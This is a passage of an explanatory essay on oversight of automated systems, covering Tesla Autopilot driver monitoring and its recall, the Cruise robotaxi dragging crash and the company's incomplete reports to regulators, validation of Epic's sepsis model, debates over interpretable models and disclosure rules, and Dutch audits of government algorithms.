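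These drivers had met the criteria that Tesla's software used to check they were engaged, so the check had measured something other than attention. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. Autosteer also resisted manual steering, and switched off if the driver persisted. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved. NHTSA objected to the name "Autopilot" too, since rivals used more modest words such as "assist".

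The accidental overrides show that even a driver who acts can fail to take control. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer, but the cruise control kept the car moving, and some drivers apparently did not realise that nobody was steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA analysed in detail, the car crashed within five seconds of the override.

These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out every driver who took over in time. They show that takeovers failed in a recurring and avoidable way, but not how often takeovers failed or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

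Tesla maintains that Autopilot makes driving safer. According to EV InFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, the company recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, and one per 1.4 million miles without it. But people use Autopilot mostly on major highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. Tesla also usually counts only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and it learns of these only if the car still has a working antenna and a mobile signal. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed, and noted that airbags go off in only 18% of police-recorded crashes in the US.

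Tesla also says that Autopilot is safer "when used properly". The Associated Press (2024) reported that the company tells owners the system cannot drive the car and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. This warning makes drivers responsible but does not ensure that they pay attention.

### A recall for two million cars

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. Tesla said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it was acting "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The remedy was an over-the-air software update.

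NHTSA later described the update as having five parts. One dealt with accidental overrides. Drivers could choose a setting that turned Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, turning the wheel switched off cruise control as well as Autosteer. The update was also meant to make the warnings to drivers more effective.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars and worrying results from the agency's own tests. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This makes the drivers who most need that part of the remedy the least likely to use it.

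In one test, NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and compared cars with and without the update. Testers could find no difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also asked Tesla how it had used research on human behaviour to test the remedy. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

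By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit come close to that rate. However, the figure measures installations, and the second inquiry was about whether the update keeps drivers attentive.

### Crash data in the Benavides trial

Investigators can judge whether a driver had time to take over only if they have the car's data. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. A young couple, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

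For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the crash data they wanted. The lawyers then hired a specialist to examine the car's Autopilot computer. The specialist found evidence that the car had sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash, the Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla then located its copy. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it.

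On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver was solely at fault and that no car could have prevented the crash while he was pressing the accelerator. Tesla said it would appeal.

The car saved the data and sent it to Tesla, but the victims' lawyers obtained it only because they had the car's computer and someone who could read it. NHTSA has wider powers to demand data, yet it also depended on Tesla. For the 510 most recent crashes in its review, the agency relied mainly on the company's written accounts and had video and data logs for only some.

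### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise had far better records of its crash on 2 October 2023, when one of its empty driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a regulatory filing, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports and added the safety-engineering analysis that both had left out. He advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best light.

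The taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman began to cross there against the signal. The times below are in seconds before or after the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, in the taxi's lane |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic then blocks her way |
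| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The software had been tracking the woman for half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

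The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's. It therefore did not identify the risk that the Nissan would hit her. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because something was in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her entirely if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. In its summary, however, Exponent wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. These statements are hard to reconcile, because reacting to the first collision would have given the taxi up to two more seconds. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. They typically need two to three seconds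 to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the taxi's speed takes more than another second, so a person in its place would probably have hit her too.

### Why the taxi moved again

After the impact, the taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then drove on, which a person would almost certainly not have done. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and remained stopped to investigate.

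Cruise had programmed the taxi to respond to a collision in one of two main ways, by staying where it was or by pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the taxi had hit, how severe the collision seemed and which side of the taxi was hit. To locate the impact, the software used the object's last tracked position. But the woman was lying so close to the front of the taxi that its lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could hardly detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less serious than a frontal one, and chose to pull over.

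Pulling over meant stopping in the outermost lane, where the taxi already was. But a labelling error in its digital map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better place to stop. It seems either a correct map or a correct impact location would have kept the taxi still.

After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as if it might be a person. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not help in this crash because the software had the person's position wrong.

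As the taxi moved, the woman's body made one of its wheels spin. The software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates, wrongly classified this as a mechanical fault and stopped the taxi. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond malfunctions to what a design fails to account for.

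### When stopping is safe and when moving is

Cruise's taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

Pulling over is reasonable after most minor collisions, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The city had repeatedly complained about Cruise taxis stopping in traffic lanes, and Koopman suspects that these complaints encouraged the company to get its cars moving quickly. With someone under the car, though, moving was the most dangerous thing it could do. The safe state depended on whether anyone was under the car, and the software did not have that information.

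Cruise had matched its fallback manoeuvres mainly to how well the taxi could still drive. At the third of five levels of malfunction, the taxi pulled over, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. Such a scale works for a broken sensor, but it cannot show whether the space around and beneath the car is clear.

Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it is certain where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it wait briefly for a human. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over.

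Such a rule is an interlock. It would have kept the taxi still even though the software had misjudged the impact, because the taxi had detected that it hit something that might be a person. But a taxi that loses its connection could block a street for a long time, and one that stops on a railway crossing should not wait for permission to leave. Designers would need exceptions for such places, and each exception would again depend on the software correctly identifying where the taxi is.

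Cruise chose to improve its collision detection instead. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of its driverless software and says an updated taxi would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. At the estimated rates, the chance of encountering this fault at least once in 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%, so the clean record was weak evidence that the fault did not exist. A hazard analysis covering what might be under the car could have found the fault without any driving.

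### What regulators were told

Cruise had plenty of evidence that night beyond the remote assistants. Contractors at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing how far the taxi had moved. A 45-second video from nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., although the system did not notify staff until 6:28. But the company at first recorded the crash as a minor collision, and it appears not to have interviewed the remote assistants until more than a week later.

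Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. They decided to play the video at each meeting, let it "speak for itself", and mention the dragging only if someone asked.

How well this worked depended on the internet connection. At a meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly. The officials noticed the second movement at once, asked to see the video again and questioned Cruise about it. Other agencies learned much less:

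- **NHTSA** did not see the dragging, because the connection was poor and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. Cruise sent a copy that afternoon. But NHTSA also requires a written report that covers what happened after a crash, and Cruise's report omitted the dragging. A second report, a week later, said there was nothing to add.
- **The California DMV**, which licenses driverless cars, said that Cruise had not shown it the dragging. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting said they had played the full video. An examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter.
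- **The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)**, which regulates paid rides, heard about the crash by phone. According to a declaration by its analyst, filed by CPUC (2023), a Cruise employee said that the taxi had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. He maintains that he offered to show the video, which the analyst denies.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped running them elsewhere too. The later fines were small by comparison. The CPUC imposed $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.

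The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced the last penalty, a criminal one of $500,000. Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution for three years while the company improved its compliance.

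That admission is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Quinn Emanuel reached ten months earlier. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead them. It had not interviewed the regulators. In a commentary, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also points out that the firm's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Even so, the report quotes employees' messages at length, and because Cruise published it, it is the source of most of what outsiders know about the failure.

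NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report, for at least two years, how many miles its cars drove, which software updates would affect their driving and how it measured their safety. IIHS had been able to calculate crash rates only for Waymo because it lacked mileage data for other operators, and these reports would have supplied that data for Cruise. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, less than three months after the settlement.

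## A sepsis warning model in American hospitals

A driver supervising Autopilot may have only seconds to correct it, but a doctor who receives a computer's warning about a patient usually has time to examine the patient before deciding what to do. The doctor and the hospital that bought the software still have to judge how far to trust the warning, and transparency is supposed to help them do that.

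Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to mistake for another illness. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals started using the model before any outside researchers had published a test of it.

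### What the first outside test found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran that test on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by combining federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes, but counted a code only if the patient also had two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours.

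The hospitals raised an alert when the score reached 6. The published totals give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of stays without sepsis in which it raised no alert, was 83%. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%. The negative predictive value, the share of stays without an alert that were free of sepsis, was 95%, compared with 93% for a model that never raised an alert.

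Unlike these four figures, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the alert threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

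The model did even worse when judged by what it added to ordinary care. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of these.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had timed its onset by when a clinician ordered antibiotics or tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics is good evidence that a doctor already suspects sepsis, so a warning based on it is unnecessary. The developers of the health-care model that Kroll and colleagues describe also chose the wrong thing to predict, using costs as a stand-in for illness.

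Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more patients. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which is measured across all thresholds. Epic's argument about tuning the model to local patients is stronger, and Epic built such tuning into the next version.

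### Why a rare condition produces so many false alarms

Even a much better model would raise mostly false alarms in many hospitals. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients.

| Patients with sepsis | Cases found | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
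|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,200 | 800 | 60% |
| 700 (7%) | 420 | 930 | 31% |
| 200 (2%) | 120 | 980 | 11% |

The model performs equally well in every row, but as sepsis becomes rarer, there are fewer cases to find and more patients without sepsis to flag by mistake. The monitor for a collision-avoidance network would intervene needlessly for the same reason.

Real hospital data follow this pattern. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, so it produced about six false alerts for every true one.

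Staff who see many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. How many false alarms a hospital can tolerate depends on how much work or harm each one causes. A nurse can take a second look at eight patients to find one case of sepsis, but giving all eight strong antibiotics would be hard to justify.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

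| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

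MetroHealth had the highest AUC but fewer correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The results leave out some patients whom a hospital would want to identify. Epic advises ignoring scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The measured accuracy may also be too high, because the study counted sepsis only where clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced,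 which makes a large overestimate less likely.

Hospitals again adopted the model before it had been widely tested. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but nobody had published an external study of it across several health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### From accurate alerts to better outcomes

The Epic studies measured whether the scores were accurate, not whether patients did better. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried to measure how their own model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), affected patient outcomes at five hospitals.

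*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams et al., 2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry et al., 2022) compared outcomes among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 30 patients in that group.

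Faster responses to alerts may not have caused the whole difference. The prospective study followed patients while TREWS was in use, but it did not assign alerts or responses at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is typical and easy to treat. A well-staffed ward may respond faster to alerts and also give better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment can remove the effects of such differences only if the records capture them.

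The comparison also included only patients who had alerts. Outcomes were better when clinicians responded quickly, as one would expect if the system works, but the comparison can't show how many of the patients would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded a company that sells the technology.

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports one that tested Epic's first model at MetroHealth. For about half of the roughly 600 emergency patients, the record displayed a warning and notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that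 a mediocre model can be useful if someone is assigned to respond to it.

### Three things people mean by a transparent model

Epic denied that its model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs, and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. The researchers objected that the model's performance documents were confidential and that no independent experts had reviewed them. Both accounts can be true because "transparency" can mean at least three things.

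A developer can publish how well a model performs, which patients it was tested on and how the outcome was defined. A model can be interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its whole calculation. Software can also explain a single output, for example by listing the measurements that raised a patient's score or colouring the parts of an X-ray that influenced a diagnosis.

Epic's first version was a logistic regression, an interpretable type of model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A doctor who read the list of inputs could have noticed the antibiotics and asked why they were there. But nobody could have worked out from the weights that its AUC at Michigan would be 0.63, because measuring that required patients' records and a defensible definition of sepsis.

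### Readable models or tested black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A black box is a model whose calculation is secret or too complicated for people to follow. Developers often explain one by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Rudin points out that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, the developer could use it instead of the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the user does not know which.

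Rudin also argues that interpretable models can be just as accurate, at least for data in meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure. In one example, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use. More generally, she argues that a data set usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple.

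*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see the rule and remove it. A neural network trained on the same records might have contained the rule without anyone noticing.

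Defenders of black boxes reply that doctors have long relied on treatments they don't understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Evidence that it worked justified its use. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly favor thorough validation, because they consider current methods of explaining single outputs too unreliable to reassure anyone about a particular decision.

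The comparison with drugs is imperfect because evidence about a sepsis model carries over less well from one hospital to another. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere and human bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways, whereas a sepsis model depends on when staff order blood tests and how they record them. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. When a black-box model fails at a new hospital, its users have little information about why.

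The second version of Epic's model gives some support to the view that less interpretable models perform better. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it much harder to read than the first version, and it performs better. But Epic also revised its methods and added local tuning, so the improvement does not show that readability had limited the first version's performance. For data like these, a developer could settle the question by also training the best interpretable model it can and publishing the results for both. An interpretable model would need the same external validation, but reviewers would have a better chance of repairing it if it failed.

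### Explanations and a biased model

Explanations of individual outputs are the easiest kind of transparency to add, and developers often offer them as a safeguard. If a model relies on something irrelevant, the explanation should show this to the doctor. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this idea in a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians.

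The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they also saw a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians were also shown heat maps on the X-ray as explanations. The researchers made some of the models biased on purpose. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas that had nothing to do with pneumonia.

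Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered performance by eleven points, far more than the standard model raised it. The explanations recovered about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance.

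This was an online survey, so clinicians could not examine the patient or learn over months that a model was unreliable. Heat maps are also a crude form of explanation, because they show which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction but not how. A sentence such as "predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80" might have worked better. But many products use heat maps, and hospitals have little evidence that these will expose a biased model.

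### The American disclosure rule and its removal

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required certified health-record software to give users 31 pieces of information, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool it supplies. They include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and validation results. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, encouraged doctors in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) to ask their managers and suppliers for the source attributes.

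In ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the agency later proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all of this "model card" requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model cards. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers will also no longer have to keep their risk management and source attributes up to date. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

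ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the main readers had always been the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software, not the doctors at the bedside. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review. The European Union is moving in the opposite direction, with duties to inform the organisations that use high-risk systems.

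The commenters are right that hospitals need this information. A committee that had seen how Epic defined sepsis in 2018 could have questioned the definition before switching the model on. But a model card is the developer's own account, and one for the first version would presumably have listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, as Epic's information sheet did. Hospitals would have known from the card what to check, but someone would still have had to check it. After December, a hospital can demand the same information in its purchase contract, though a small hospital has less power to insist than a large one.

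### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A model card describes one version of a model, and developers keep producing new versions. Aircraft and medical-device makers handle modifications through change control. Engineers describe a proposed change, work out what else it could affect, repeat the relevant tests and obtain approval before releasing it. If a model improves with each batch of new data, requiring developers to apply to the regulator every time would be slow enough to discourage useful updates.

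In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices asks for three things:

- a description of the planned modifications, such as retraining on data from new hospitals;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and the way users will receive it;
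- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. Other changes may need a new submission, and the plan can't change what the device is for.

Suppose the maker of a sepsis alert planned to retrain it every year. The protocol might require each version to catch at least 80% of cases in a test set that the developers never train on, with no more false alarms than before and no large drop in performance for any group of patients. A version that failed would not be released. This keeps the essential feature of change control, setting the criteria before seeing the results. It also shifts much of the regulator's work from reviewing each new version to reviewing the test, so a weak test could let through a series of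 bad updates.

All four health systems in the 2026 study had tuned Epic's second version using data from their own patients, so each was using a slightly different model. A developer's test of the original would not cover any of the tuned versions.

### When the hospital changes and the model does not

A model's performance can also decline when the model itself hasn't changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, its sepsis model will be subject to data drift. A new treatment that causes fever without infection would produce concept drift, because fever would then be weaker evidence of sepsis.

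*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with an alert from the first version of Epic's model rose from 9% to 21% at the start of the pandemic. Some of the rise was legitimate, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021).

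It is easy to count alerts or compare this month's blood tests with last year's. These measures can show that something has changed, but not whether the model still works. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers use them as proxies because the true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running.

Sepsis alerts can also change the outcomes used to evaluate them. If a doctor responds to an alert and treats an infection before any organ fails, the record may show no sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm even though it was correct. If an alert instead prompts cultures and antibiotics for a patient with some other illness, the record may show sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. A hospital could avoid this by temporarily hiding the scores from staff, but Wong and colleagues could not run both versions this way because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient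 care.

Even with perfect records, a hospital needs about 150 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the rate in the 2026 study, the University of Michigan's hospital would see that many in two weeks. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need 15 months, and would probably have to pool its results with those of similar hospitals to detect the decline sooner.

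## Audits of welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

A welfare office learns whether a claimant broke the rules only if it investigates that claimant, whereas a hospital can often find out later whether a patient had sepsis, even if no alert went off. When a risk score decides whom to investigate, the office doesn't see the score's mistakes about everyone else, and the people selected may never learn that a score was involved. Someone outside the office has to look for the mistakes, which is possible only if the system is auditable.

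Dutch auditors and journalists have examined several welfare-fraud scoring systems in detail, in large part because of a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's benefits department had discriminated by using nationality in a risk model.

### Nine algorithms and one set of questions

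The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks the spending and performance of Dutch central government. It found that the government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so it wrote one and published it with *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The list's questions cover governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles such as fairness apply to all four. They include whether anyone has written down the algorithm's purpose, whether staff test its results for bias, and whether logs record when someone changed it. Auditors also ask about target leakage, where a model's inputs already contain the answer, as when Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input.

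In 2022 the court applied the list to nine algorithms. According to its full report in Dutch, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), at least two auditors used documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

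| Use | Type | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed | – |
| Matching traffic fines to addresses | Data exchange | Passed | – |
| Alerting councils to possible errors in welfare payments | Data exchange | Passed | – |
| Covid support for businesses | Risk model | Failed | IT controls |
| Housing benefit | Decision tree | Failed | IT controls |
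| State pensions | Decision tree | Failed | IT controls |
| Finding migrants' earlier registrations | Search function | Failed | No clear division of duties with the supplier |
| Checking passport photos | Image recognition | Failed | No insight into the supplier's algorithm |
| Forecasting crime by place and time | Learned model | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. The other two were the only complex ones in the audit. None of the six organisations that failed could tell whether only the right staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. The court had been reporting this ordinary IT problem across government for years.

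The passport-photo checker was a black box to the agency because it had outsourced the software without clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. The software might have rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often without the agency noticing. Most of the algorithms were not black boxes to the court's own auditors, because the organisations let them inspect the models and could explain roughly how the models worked.

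The court chose algorithms it thought were risky, so its results don't imply that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail. The junior minister for digitisation asked the ministries' own experts whether the six that failed could stay in use, and they judged the risks sufficiently under control for the time being. The police and the migration service disputed some of the findings, and the court called their responses worrying.

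### One auditor and 433 systems

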